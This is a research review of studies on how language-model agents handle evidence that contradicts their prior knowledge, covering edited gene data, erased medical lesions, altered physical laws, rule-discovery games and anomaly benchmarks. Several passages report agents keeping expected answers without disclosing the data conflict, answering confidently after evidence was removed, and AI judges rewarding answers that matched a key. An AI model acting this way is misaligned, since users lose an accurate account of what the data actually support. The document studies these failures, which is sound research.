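On the 18 single-cell questions, the three Claude Code agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% with only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Random variation doesn't explain the drop, because the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time after null edits, the same rate as when they repeated a run on the original file.

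After a withdrawal, the Claude agents flagged the missing evidence in 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they gave the official answer anyway. They probably detected the loss more often than they flagged it, since they claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 16% of withdrawal runs. After a flip, they followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In the rest, they chose a third option or gave no answer.

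Haiku 4.5, the least accurate agent, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, while Sonnet 5 in Claude Code answered everything correctly and had the lowest. This is weak evidence that more knowledgeable models attend less to data. The correlation across agents (Kendall's τ = −0.54) could easily be due to chance, since there were only six agents and two used the same model. Haiku also gained credit by changing its answer after withdrawals without flagging anything. On the strict version, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%. The order was still inverted, but the highest and lowest scores differed by two questions out of 18.

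The results were different on the synthetic genetics problems, where memory is little help. The agents had to report numbers within a set tolerance, and Opus 5.5 passed 42% of the time, Sonnet 5 17% and Haiku 4.5 never. Zhang and Li therefore checked whether an agent's own estimate changed in the right way after a flip. In one problem, about loops in folded DNA, exchanging the patient and control samples should reverse the sign of the result. Opus 5.5's estimate went from 1.87 to −1.87, while the true value went from 2.40 to −2.40. The sign reversed as it should, but both estimates were outside the tolerance. The Claude agents' answers changed correctly in 53% of runs, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). The agents mainly struggled to do the analysis precisely, and there is little sign that they ignored the data.

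### Hiding the gene names

Zhang and Li also tested the effect of labels directly, which Posit's researchers had not done. For the ten questions that named genes, they replaced every gene name in the questions and files with an arbitrary code, and confirmed that the data still supported the same options.

| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
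| Correct with original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed the flip | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

With codes, accuracy without data fell to roughly chance, but accuracy with data barely changed. So the agents could do the analysis, and they nearly always followed its result when they had no other source for the answer. The two GPT models changed in the same way. The models still recognised the study behind one of the ten questions from its description, but leaving that question out made little difference. This is good evidence that the names caused many agents to keep the original answer.

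The gene-name experiment can't distinguish an agent that kept to its prior without good reason from one that had good reason to distrust the file. A gene name can suggest the expected answer to a model, but it also provides the knowledge needed to judge whether a measurement is believable. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports that when researchers anonymised the variable names in numerical prediction tasks, the models' reasoning no longer clustered by subject, and its most characteristic words became generic ones such as "feature" and "numerical". An agent that kept PECAM1 because it correctly suspected a swapped column would also start following the flipped data once the names were gone.

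Codes helped less when evidence was removed. The official answer still earned 52% of the available credit, down from 79%. Agents checked the three genes still in the data, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one.

### Whether keeping the prior is good science

Distrusting data that contradict well-established biology can be good practice, and Bayes' rule can support it. RHO is the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells. In one flip, Zhang and Li moved its activity from rods to cones. Claude Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in cones, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. It was right to suspect the column, which Zhang and Li had altered.

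The wording of some questions also favours answers from prior knowledge. For example, the tendon question was which marker "was used to identify" endothelial cells. The answer depends on what a published study did, so editing the file can't change it.

Neither argument excuses failing to report the conflict, even where the answer itself was reasonable. Zhang and Li report that most runs that kept the original answer after a flip never mentioned a conflict. The agents did hedge in a separate field where they rated the support for their answer. Only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the flip. A user who checked that field would learn that the evidence was incomplete, but not that the file pointed to a different gene. Sonnet's RHO answer did report the conflict, giving the odd measurement, its explanation and the basis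 for its choice.

Zhang and Li's other reply to the objection is less convincing. They argue that implausible data can't be the whole explanation, because agents followed only 67% of the flips that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. But there were only seven such questions. The Claude agents followed the flip in every run on four of them and never followed it on two, one of which allows a second valid analysis. Agents usually followed the data when the reversed result looked ordinary, which isn't clear from the average.

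The edits are artificial, which limits what can be concluded from the objection. Analysts do find mislabelled columns, but rarely a file in which two genes' values have been swapped in every cell and nothing else is wrong. A better test of whether models can accept a real surprise would use results that a sound study could have produced. All 18 questions also came from published work in which the expected answer was right, whereas in new research nobody knows yet whether the expected answer is right.

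### How the benchmark and AI judges scored the agents

After a flip, the benchmark still compared answers with its original key, so agents lost credit for following the reversed data and kept it for ignoring them. This does not affect ordinary users of the benchmark, who never receive flipped files. The test of AI judges was more informative. These judges are language models that read an agent's trace and grade the quality of its analysis, so they could in principle notice that the agent's own results contradicted its answer.

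Zhang and Li gave their judges the original key and did not tell them about the edits. They then calculated the probability that a run that followed the flip would outscore one that did not, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 would mean that a judge favored neither kind of run. The value was 0.12 for the Claude Opus 5.5 judge and 0.10 for the GPT-5.6 Sol judge, almost the same as the 0.11 for the official score. The judges followed the key even when the trace included a statement that the evidence was missing.

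Zhang and Li tried three repairs:

- **An option to decline.** They added "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" to each question. The Claude agents never chose it on intact files, so it produced no false alarms, but chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs. The credit awarded after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. After flips it fell only from 30% to 21%, as one would expect, because flipped data do support an answer.
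- **A different instruction for the judges.** Telling the judges that a match with the key was not enough, and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, raised the probability to 0.83 for the Opus judge and 0.73 for the GPT judge. Both still gave some credit to answers after withdrawals.
- **Credit for changing in the right way.** On the synthetic problems, grading an agent's flipped answer against its own original answer gave credit to agents that tracked the data but missed the tolerance.

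The first repair shows that the forced choice contributed to the original result. When Zhang and Li deleted another gene, TMPRSS2, Sonnet 5 reported that it was missing but still gave the official answer, which it called "a low-confidence extrapolation". When given the extra option, the same model declined to answer. The option may also have prompted agents to consider whether anything was missing, so the 57% does not measure how often they notice without a prompt.

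### Tests with medical images and software

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine commercial models, some newer than those in Zhang and Li's study. They used software to paint over polyps, tumours and other lesions in 219 images, then asked whether the lesion or an abnormality was present. As a control, they painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The models still reported a finding in 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the images with erased lesions, with GPT-6 Astra at 59%. No model reported a finding when the image was blank, so the question alone did not produce the answer.

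These figures overstate the effect for two reasons. The models reported findings in 9–31% of ordinary images without lesions, so some of their answers were false alarms. The erasures were also imperfect, because when Gurram and colleagues showed 36 of them to specialists, the specialists accepted only 20 as free of the finding. On those 20, the models still reported it 43% of the time, which is good evidence, though from a small sample, that part of the effect is real.

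Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images. After training, it wrongly reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present, but it was no better than before at distinguishing frames with polyps from frames without them in pairs of unedited colonoscopy video frames. A model can apparently learn to respond to artificial edits without getting better at reading natural images, and training on flipped gene files could have the same result.

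In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels of two groups of cells in a longer biological analysis and left the measurements unchanged. Many models either relabelled the result to match the expected biology or followed the data only partly and then overgeneralised. The paper gives no counts of these errors.

Agents doing software work also notice things without acting on them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed solutions to the tasks in the agents' working environments. On the Terminal-Bench benchmark, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, they saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in over 90% of runs but used it in under 7%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity. Some agents may instead have considered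 the command cheating, and if so, they were right to ignore it. But if an agent doesn't report the command or why it avoided it, the user won't know about either.

### Altered laws of nature

In other experiments, models have to work out a scientific law that differs from the one in textbooks. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models four observations from a simulator and asked for the formula behind them. GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in 66.7% of runs on 20 classical laws, but in none of the runs on altered versions of those laws. Exact recovery is a strict standard, but the model's prediction score also fell from 0.999 to 0.444, on a scale where 1 means no error.

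This looks like the influence of the prior, but the model could still identify the altered laws when Zhao and colleagues supplied both versions as candidates. It recovered the altered law in 88.3% of runs and the original in 81.7%. Four observations are enough to recognise a familiar formula, but a person or a model may need more to construct an unfamiliar one.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let 14 models choose their own experiments on simulators that added new terms to published formulas (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*). On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all 14 recovered the published part but none found the complete law. Across 118 problems, however, models found the complete law about as often when every model could recite the published formula beforehand as when none could (12–13% of the time). GPT-6 did best, finding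 the complete law 42% of the time. Familiarity with a formula helped models find the published part and did not noticeably stop them from finding the new terms.

Models do worse when they aren't asked to find a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) tested 12 models in simulated worlds where they could move objects and build tools but were given no hints that the physics was unusual. Only one model made any discoveries.

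### When models follow the evidence too readily

Research suggests that models don't always favour their prior knowledge when it conflicts with the text they receive. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer only from a passage. GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate when the passage contradicted its beliefs in an implausible way than when it agreed with them. But when the model was told to rely only on its own knowledge, a plausible passage that contradicted its beliefs cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, and an implausible one cut it to 71.8%. The model gave some weight to both sources whatever its instructions, and more weight to a believable passage.

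Earlier studies also had conflicting results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares one in which models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time with another in which they followed the supplied text 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. It notes that the first study only replaced names in a passage, while the second wrote fluent passages supporting the new answer. If this is right, a bare column of numbers that contradicts a famous gene's function is relatively easy for a model to disregard.

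An agent's prior beliefs can also influence its analysis when it isn't recalling an answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents the same data and question but assigned them opposing beliefs. The agents reported different and often opposite conclusions.

In other experiments, models followed new evidence too readily. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models choosing successive experiments changed their beliefs more after each result than a rational agent would. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues replaced the treatments in clinical trial reports with made-up words, unrelated drugs, household objects or poisons. Nine models, now mostly outdated, generally accepted the reports and described the benefits confidently. Some mentioned the absurdity in their reasoning but then explained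 it away, as when one took a SIM card to be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

Mo and colleagues explicitly asked their models what the supplied studies showed, and the models had no remembered trial of a SIM card to use instead. Zhang and Li's agents already knew what PECAM1 does. This difference may explain why Mo and colleagues' models followed the evidence and Zhang and Li's agents often didn't. Both left users without a warning that something was wrong, and telling models to trust the data more would not fix that. Telling Mo and colleagues' models to be sceptical didn't help much either. Even with that instruction, swapping in a false treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

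## Rule-discovery games

In most of the experiments described so far, the models analysed data that somebody else had chosen. An analyst who notices something odd also has to decide what to look at next, and a poor choice can leave a wrong belief uncorrected, even if the analyst reads the results carefully. Psychologists have studied this choice since at least the 1950s with games in which a player asks questions to work out a hidden rule. AI researchers have adapted these games for language models.

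### Wason's task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind. To find it, they wrote sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they carried on for up to 45 minutes. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

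Most people first think of something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two. A test is compatible with a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts that the answer will be yes, and incompatible if it predicts no. In a successful game, a player might make these five tests:

| Current hypothesis | Proposed numbers | Test | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | 8, 10, 12 | Compatible | Yes | The hypothesis survives |
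| Even numbers rising by two | 3, 5, 7 | Incompatible | Yes | The numbers need not be even |
| Numbers rising by two | 10, 11, 50 | Incompatible | Yes | The gaps need not be two |
| Rising numbers | 6, 4, 2 | Incompatible | No | The hypothesis survives |
| Rising numbers | 1, 7, 13 | Compatible | Yes | The player announces the rule |

Wason measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones. Here the ratio is 3/2, or 1.5. A player who tried only 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 100-102-104 would have a ratio of zero, and all three answers would seem to confirm the player's rule even though it was wrong.

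Six students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. The six had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the 22. (Wason's count was slightly more complicated than the one above, because he compared each stated reason with all later sets as well as the current one.) The six also proposed more sets before their first announcement, an average of 8.0 compared with 3.7 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had made no incompatible tests.

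Some students had trouble giving up a rule even after Wason told them it was wrong. In more than half of these cases, the next set they proposed still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first said that the middle number was the mean of the other two. After more tests, she announced that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third. She gave up after 45 minutes.

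### When compatible tests are a good strategy

Wason's results became a standard example of confirmation bias, but Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that he had designed the game so that a usually sensible strategy would fail. They call it positive testing, which means examining cases where one expects the answer to be yes. A positive test can refute a hypothesis, since the answer may turn out to be no. Whether this can happen depends on how the hypothesis relates to the hidden rule. Suppose the player believes that the rule is "rising by two":

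| Hidden rule | The hypothesis is | Can a compatible test refute it? | Can an incompatible test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | Too narrow | No | Yes |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Yes | No |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Yes | Yes |

Positive testing therefore fails when the hidden rule covers everything the hypothesis covers and more, as Wason's rule did. If the hypothesis is instead too broad, a player who tests only cases that don't fit it will never discover the mistake.

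Klayman and Ha also show that positive tests are more likely to expose an error when the thing to be predicted is rare. Let *p* be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out the same number of cases, though not exactly the right ones. Then:

$$P(\text{refuted by a positive test}) = \frac{1-p}{p} \times P(\text{refuted by a negative test})$$

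For example, suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and that a doctor lists 100 people who might have it, 60 of whom do. If the doctor examines someone on the list, there is a 40% chance of finding a healthy person and learning that the hypothesis is wrong. If the doctor examines one of the other 9,900, the chance of finding one of the 40 missed patients is 0.4%. Examining someone on the list, which is the positive test, is 99 times as likely to reveal the error.

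Wason's rule is fairly rare too, since only about one in six sets of three numbers is in increasing order. But "rising by two" covers far fewer sets, so the calculation, which assumes that the hypothesis and the rule are equally broad, doesn't apply. Real analysts seldom know whether their hypothesis is about as broad as the true rule or much narrower. A low ratio of incompatible to compatible tests is therefore evidence of poor testing only when the researcher knows that the player's hypotheses tend to be too narrow.

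### Language models in Wason's game

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a harder version of the game, with 16 hidden rules and five starting sets for each, for a total of 80 games. Each starting set fitted three plausible rules besides the hidden one. The numbers -9, 55 and -71, for example, are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, have mixed signs and include a multiple of three. The model had up to 45 turns, and on each turn it stated its current guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule.

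The paper counts eleven models, but three, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, appear twice, once with "thinking" (written reasoning before each answer) and once without. Without help, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven made fewer incompatible tests than compatible ones, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. The models were not told whether their guesses were right, and a game counted as won if any guess matched the rule, even if the model later abandoned it.

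Models with higher ratios tended to win more often, but thinking improved results without raising the ratios. With thinking, the three Qwen3 models' win rates rose from 6%, 23% and 33% to 21%, 34% and 41%, while their ratios fell from 0.35, 0.72 and 0.50 to 0.15, 0.19 and 0.14. Thinking may have helped them propose better candidate rules or learn more from each answer, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

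Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the player to pick one property of the last set and propose a set with the opposite property, such as a falling set after 8-10-12. "Dual goal" tells the player that every set follows one of two rules, called DAX and MED. DAX is the hidden rule and MED covers everything else, so the answers give the same information as yes and no.

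| Averages | No help | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with thinking (6 models) | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Success without thinking (5 models) | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Ratio with thinking | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Ratio without thinking | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in models with thinking enabled. With thinking disabled, the instruction to think in opposites raised the success rate slightly, and the dual-goal instruction lowered it.

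The dual goal may work for a different reason than its higher ratio suggests. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which the same DAX and MED labels greatly improved people's results, although the players made even fewer tests that they expected to break the DAX rule. They treated MED as a second hypothesis and looked for examples of it. When a model does this, a set chosen to fit its MED guess will usually count as incompatible with its DAX guess. This raises the ratio, but the model may still be looking for confirmation of both hypotheses.

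Both instructions give the player a specific procedure, and a general warning against bias seems to help less. In an informal pilot in December 2024, eleven models tried to find ten hidden rules about lists of whole numbers, with a prompt that told them to avoid confirmation bias and try to falsify their hypotheses. They found 11% of the rules on average, and the best model found four. Many still didn't look for counterexamples, and when one turned up, some added a special case to their rule instead of dropping it. The low scores also partly reflect the models' limits, since they were weak by current standards and about a quarter of the games failed because a model could not produce an answer in the required format.

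Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models to think in opposites without being told to, using the models' own tests from games where they had been given that instruction. The models' success in Wason's game rose to about the same level as with the instruction. The training also helped in a different game, in which players work out which objects switch on a machine, but less than the instruction did.

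The most surprising gain was in mathematics. The models were told when an answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts. The smaller model solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition after training, compared with 33% before. The larger model improved from 73% to 80%, which could be chance. The smaller model apparently became more likely to abandon a failed solution, but it still had to be told that the solution had failed.

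### Newer models

All the models that Jhaveri and colleagues tested came out in 2025 or earlier. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) tested some later ones, such as GPT-5.2-Chat, in *FALSIFYBENCH*. They replaced numbers with words, partly because models have very likely read about the 2-4-6 game. A player might see a bat, a seabird and a small primate and guess "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals". The player could discover the mistake by proposing three insects, but not by proposing three more vertebrates.

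GPT-5.2-Chat found 75% of the rules, the most of the 12 models tested. Only 27% of its tests were positive, so it made about 2.7 incompatible tests for every compatible one, a higher ratio than Wason's successful students had. Models without extended reasoning made 66–82% positive tests and found at most 41% of the rules. Overall, models that made a larger share of positive tests tended to find fewer rules (rank correlation −0.78). As Klayman and Ha's analysis predicts, the strength of this relationship depends on the design, because Bertolazzi and colleagues deliberately chose starting examples that suggest too narrow a rule.

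These results don't contradict the finding that thinking lowered the ratio in Qwen3, because Jhaveri and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the same model. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared different models, which also differ in size and training. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than every model without extended reasoning.

Besides poor testing, another cause of failure was proposing the wrong kind of rule. GPT-5.2-Chat would drop a hypothesis but then try another of the wrong kind. In 92% of the games it lost, it proposed at least one rule about spelling, such as that all the words start with the same letter.

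More recent models can find quite complicated rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) has 70 text games whose rules and goal are hidden. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, a player who has learned to build bridges reaches a barrier that is too wide for one. To cross, the player must discover, usually by experimenting in a practice area, that standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long. The failed bridge is the anomaly that shows that the player's rule, though correct, is incomplete.

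Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but when Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of the rules, it won 69. This is strong evidence that finding the rules was the hard part, since the games still required just as much planning and memory once the model knew the rules. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. But the players were mostly puzzle enthusiasts, and the paper doesn't report how often people failed, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat Opus 5.

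### When to look for a different kind of rule

In Wason's game, one unexpected answer is enough to reject a hypothesis. But real data contain errors, so an analyst has to decide whether a failed prediction is noise, a harmless exception or a sign that the whole type of explanation is wrong. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small game in which the correct response can be calculated exactly.

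The game has 16 positions in a row, each labelled 0 or 1, and 8% of the labels the player sees are wrong. Under the familiar type of rule, labels are 0 below a threshold and 1 from there on. Under the richer type, they return to 0 above a second point, so the 1s form an interval. Zeros at position 15 will surprise a player who believes the rule is a threshold at position 4. The zeros might be noise or a quirk of that position, or the rule might be an interval that ends at position 14.

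To measure whether a model can tell these cases apart, Li and colleagues constructed pairs of histories that fit every threshold rule equally badly. In one history, all the anomalies lie at the top end, where a single interval explains them. In the other, they lie where no interval could. They then asked for a prediction at a position where the two types of rule disagree, and compared how far the model's prediction differed between the histories with how far an ideal Bayesian's did:

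$$\kappa = \frac{\text{difference between the model's log-odds after the two histories}}{\text{difference between the Bayesian's log-odds after the same histories}}$$

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the label matches the interval's prediction. A κ of 1 means the model responds to the pattern as strongly as the Bayesian does, and a κ of 0 means it responds only to the number of failures. Suppose the histories should raise the probability of the interval's label from 50% to 88%, a difference of 2 in log-odds. A model with a κ of 0.2 would raise it only to 60%.

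A Bayesian who initially considers intervals very unlikely also starts with a low κ but catches up as anomalies accumulate. After anomalies at three positions, even a Bayesian with a prior of only 0.5% on intervals has a κ above 0.80. The 14 language models had values between 0.09 and 0.43. None followed the course that any such prior would produce, so a strong initial belief in thresholds can't by itself explain their weak response.

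The models reacted to the failures, but they also changed their predictions at positions well below the anomalies, as if the threshold had moved. Li and colleagues conclude that the models were explaining the failures with the familiar type of rule. In Wason's game, this would be like responding to an unexpected yes by changing "rising by two" to "rising by three".

The 14 models are successive training stages of only three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The measurements come from the models' immediate predictions, without written reasoning. The result is good evidence about these models, but it only weakly supports conclusions about a frontier model that can reason at length.

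A second experiment covered the decision to pay for a better explanation. Considering a richer type of rule costs time and computation, and is worthwhile only if the improved predictions repay it. In simplified form, the condition is:

$$H\,[\,p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\delta\,] > c$$

Here *p* is the probability that the richer type is needed and *H* is the number of predictions left. Δ is the loss per prediction from ignoring the richer type when it is needed, δ is the loss per prediction from using it when it isn't, and *c* is the loss from the switch itself. If Δ is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and *c* is 4, a player with ten predictions left should switch only if *p* exceeds 83%. With 40 predictions left, the threshold falls to 33%. Two scientists can therefore reasonably differ on whether to follow up the same anomaly if one is near the end of a project and the other has just begun.

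The models' decisions hardly depended on the evidence. At points where the ideal player would switch, their predictions had moved towards the interval's labels 53–65% of the time, but ten of the 13 models tested never chose to switch there. Some information about the anomaly affected the models' predictions but not their decisions, which resembles the "noticing without acting" that Zhang and Li found in agents given edited gene data.

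When the researchers stated how much a model would gain by switching, most models responded to that number but ignored the cost and the number of predictions remaining. Three models that could reason before answering weighed all three factors correctly. When they had to estimate the gain from the history instead, only one of them finished reasoning within its limit, and it largely failed to estimate what following up an anomaly might gain.

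### Invented laws and instruments

More elaborate games replace yes-or-no questions with experiments. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe Albert, a scaffold they built at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One copy of a model proposes several hypotheses, another chooses which to test and a third carries out the experiment. Albert worked for up to 24 hours at a time in five virtual worlds, which represented chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had three to six invented instruments and about five laws unlike those on Earth, so recalling a textbook would not help.

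Results varied widely between worlds. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world and all but one of the causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the causal relationships but only two of the chemistry laws. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in ecology, genetics or physics. ARIA keeps the laws secret so that they don't enter training data, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to find.

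These figures somewhat overstate how well the models did, because Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize false laws. A model that found three real laws and invented two others would score the same as one that reported only the three real ones. But a scientist using Albert's report would need to know which of the five laws to believe.

In SciGame, Zhao and colleagues altered classical laws, and GPT-6 Astra never recovered the exact altered formula from four observations. In another version, the model designs its own experiments. It must keep at least two hypotheses, assign each a probability and predict the result under each before every experiment. This didn't help much with the altered classical laws, where the best model's success rate was 1.7%.

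Zhao and colleagues took a second set of laws from papers that appeared between April and September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. Given four observations, nine models recovered an average of 21.3% of the published formulas and 8.9% of the altered versions. The models are unlikely to have memorised the published formulas, so the altered versions were probably harder partly because the alterations made them less natural. The complete failure on altered classical laws is therefore probably not due only to memorisation.

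Choosing their own experiments helped the strongest model but not the weaker ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate of recovering the altered recent formulas exactly rose from 9.7% to 16.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. But with eight observations and a looser standard that required only accurate predictions, Astra succeeded 65.3% of the time when the researchers chose the observations and 30.6% when it chose them itself. The comparison is a little unfair to Astra, because the researchers hadn't told it to finish within eight experiments. Still, the gap suggests that even a leading model's early experiments may be less informative than an evenly planned set.

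### What changes when the answers are unreliable

In all of these games, the player knows there is a rule to find and gets a clear answer after every test. The games therefore measure how well a model follows up an unexpected result and revises its belief, but they barely test whether it can notice such a result on its own. A model that would do well in Wason's game could still average the 99s in the World Bank file, because it would get no feedback there that a prediction had failed. Longer, laboratory-style tasks test belief revision under more realistic conditions.

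Error-free answers also make revision easier. Suppose a player is 90% sure that the rule is "rising by two", with "any rising numbers" as the only alternative, and gets a yes for 10-11-50. In Wason's game, that answer rules out "rising by two". If 8% of answers are wrong, as in the game of Li and colleagues, a yes is 11.5 times as likely under the alternative (0.92/0.08), and the player should still give "rising by two" a probability of 44%. A second yes to the same question lowers the probability to 6%. A player who dropped every hypothesis at the first contrary answer would therefore do well in Wason's game but badly in the noisy one.

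Repeating a test helps only if its errors are independent between runs. Rereading a mislabelled column gives the same wrong answer every time, so a researcher has to check the labels against another source. Most of the games give players nothing comparable to check. For example, all of SciGame's simulators have no measurement noise, and most of Albert's worlds are largely deterministic.

Bertolazzi and colleagues' game contained some accidental errors, because in most cases the model that answered the player's questions was right only about 85–95% of the time. The researchers found no clear effect of these errors on success, but they checked only one test answer and one response to a guess in each game, so they could easily have missed the errors that mattered.

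In a separate ARIA test, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material. ARIA deliberately added random error to each measurement, so a mixture could look excellent by luck, but the final score depended on the material's true quality. Letting the models write their own analysis code helped surprisingly little overall. Some wrote short scripts to recheck promising mixtures, while others ran huge searches that exceeded the time limit or used many more experiments. The task rewards checking a result that looks too good, but the models knew what they were trying to maximise and did not have to notice an unmentioned problem.

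*CausalGame* (2026) comes closer to real datasets by including measurement error, selection bias (where the cases a player sees are not typical of all cases) and hidden confounders (unseen causes that make two unrelated things appear connected). Any of these can produce consistent answers that all point to the wrong rule. Collecting more observations in the same way would then only make the player more confident in that rule.

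## Benchmarks that ask models to find anomalies

Many benchmarks tell a model that the data contain something unusual and ask what or where it is. They test detection and explanation, but not whether a model notices anomalies unprompted. Their scores are still useful in practice, because an analyst can always ask a model to look for problems.

### Signals planted in tables

*SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) plants signals in 1,000-row versions of six public datasets on subjects such as bike rentals, house prices and motorway traffic. One program edits the table and records the edit. A second measures the edited table and rejects it if the signal is too weak or if another pattern makes the answer ambiguous. A third computes the correct answer.

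For example, the first program might make bike rentals peak at a moderate temperature. The second program sorts the rows into five equal groups by temperature. It accepts the table only if a single group has the highest average rentals, the planted peak lies within that group, and the averages clearly rise and then fall. The third program fits two smooth curves to the edited data and averages the positions of their peaks. The model must name the column and give the peak to within 5%.

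The benchmark has 17 types of question. Eight are about data quality, for example which label in a column stands for missing values, or which yes-or-no column marks the corrupted rows. The other nine are about how the columns affect the outcome (feature contributions), for example which column is pure noise, where an effect levels off, or which two columns matter mainly in combination.

Some of the signals imitate discoveries in real data. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Rich Caruana, who also worked on SleuthBench, and his colleagues explained in 2015 that doctors had sent the asthmatic patients to intensive care earlier and treated them more aggressively. An analyst who didn't know this might have judged these patients to be at low risk. SleuthBench imitates this pattern by giving one category an unusually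 high or low average outcome. But a model only has to name the category, so it can get full marks without working out why the category is unusual, which was the important step in the pneumonia case.

Language models have memorised many public datasets. Jia and colleagues guard against this by asking about signals that the original tables don't contain, and they can generate new versions by changing a random seed. But the real column names remain, so a model can still guess that temperature affects bike rentals. Unlike Zhang and Li, who worked with gene data, Jia and colleagues also didn't compare each model's answers on the original and edited tables, so a wrong answer could come from the model's prior expectations or from poor analysis.

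Each model answered 140 questions and could run Python code on the table. In a second round, it could also consult precomputed statistics, including a fitted curve for each column's effect and fitted effects for pairs of columns.

| Model | Data quality | Feature contributions | Feature contributions with precomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% | 82.8% |
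| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% | 53.1% |
| All six | 83.8% | 41.9% | 68.0% |

The data-quality scores are high partly because the questions reveal where to look and what to look for. In one case, the program inserts a label such as "Unknown" into a column, and the question names that column and asks which label "appears to encode missing, unknown, or not-reported values". A model can find the answer by listing the column's labels. The World Bank applicants who overlooked the 99s had no question directing them to the right column.

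Models do worse when the question doesn't mention the problem. In *RADAR*, Gu and colleagues (2025) planted missing values, outliers and logical inconsistencies in real tables and asked 2,980 ordinary questions about them. The leading models of the time did fairly well on the clean tables and much worse on the faulty ones.

Feature contributions are harder because the model has to choose both which columns to examine and how to examine them. In one question about traffic data, the program had raised traffic when exactly one of month and temperature was above its median, and lowered it otherwise. Using Python alone, GPT-5.6 Luna compared pairs of columns with several measures and wrongly chose weather description and month. Those two columns have 336 combinations of values, with about three rows per combination, and some measures of association favour such a pair by chance. With the precomputed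 statistics, Luna compared six fitted interactions and found the right pair.

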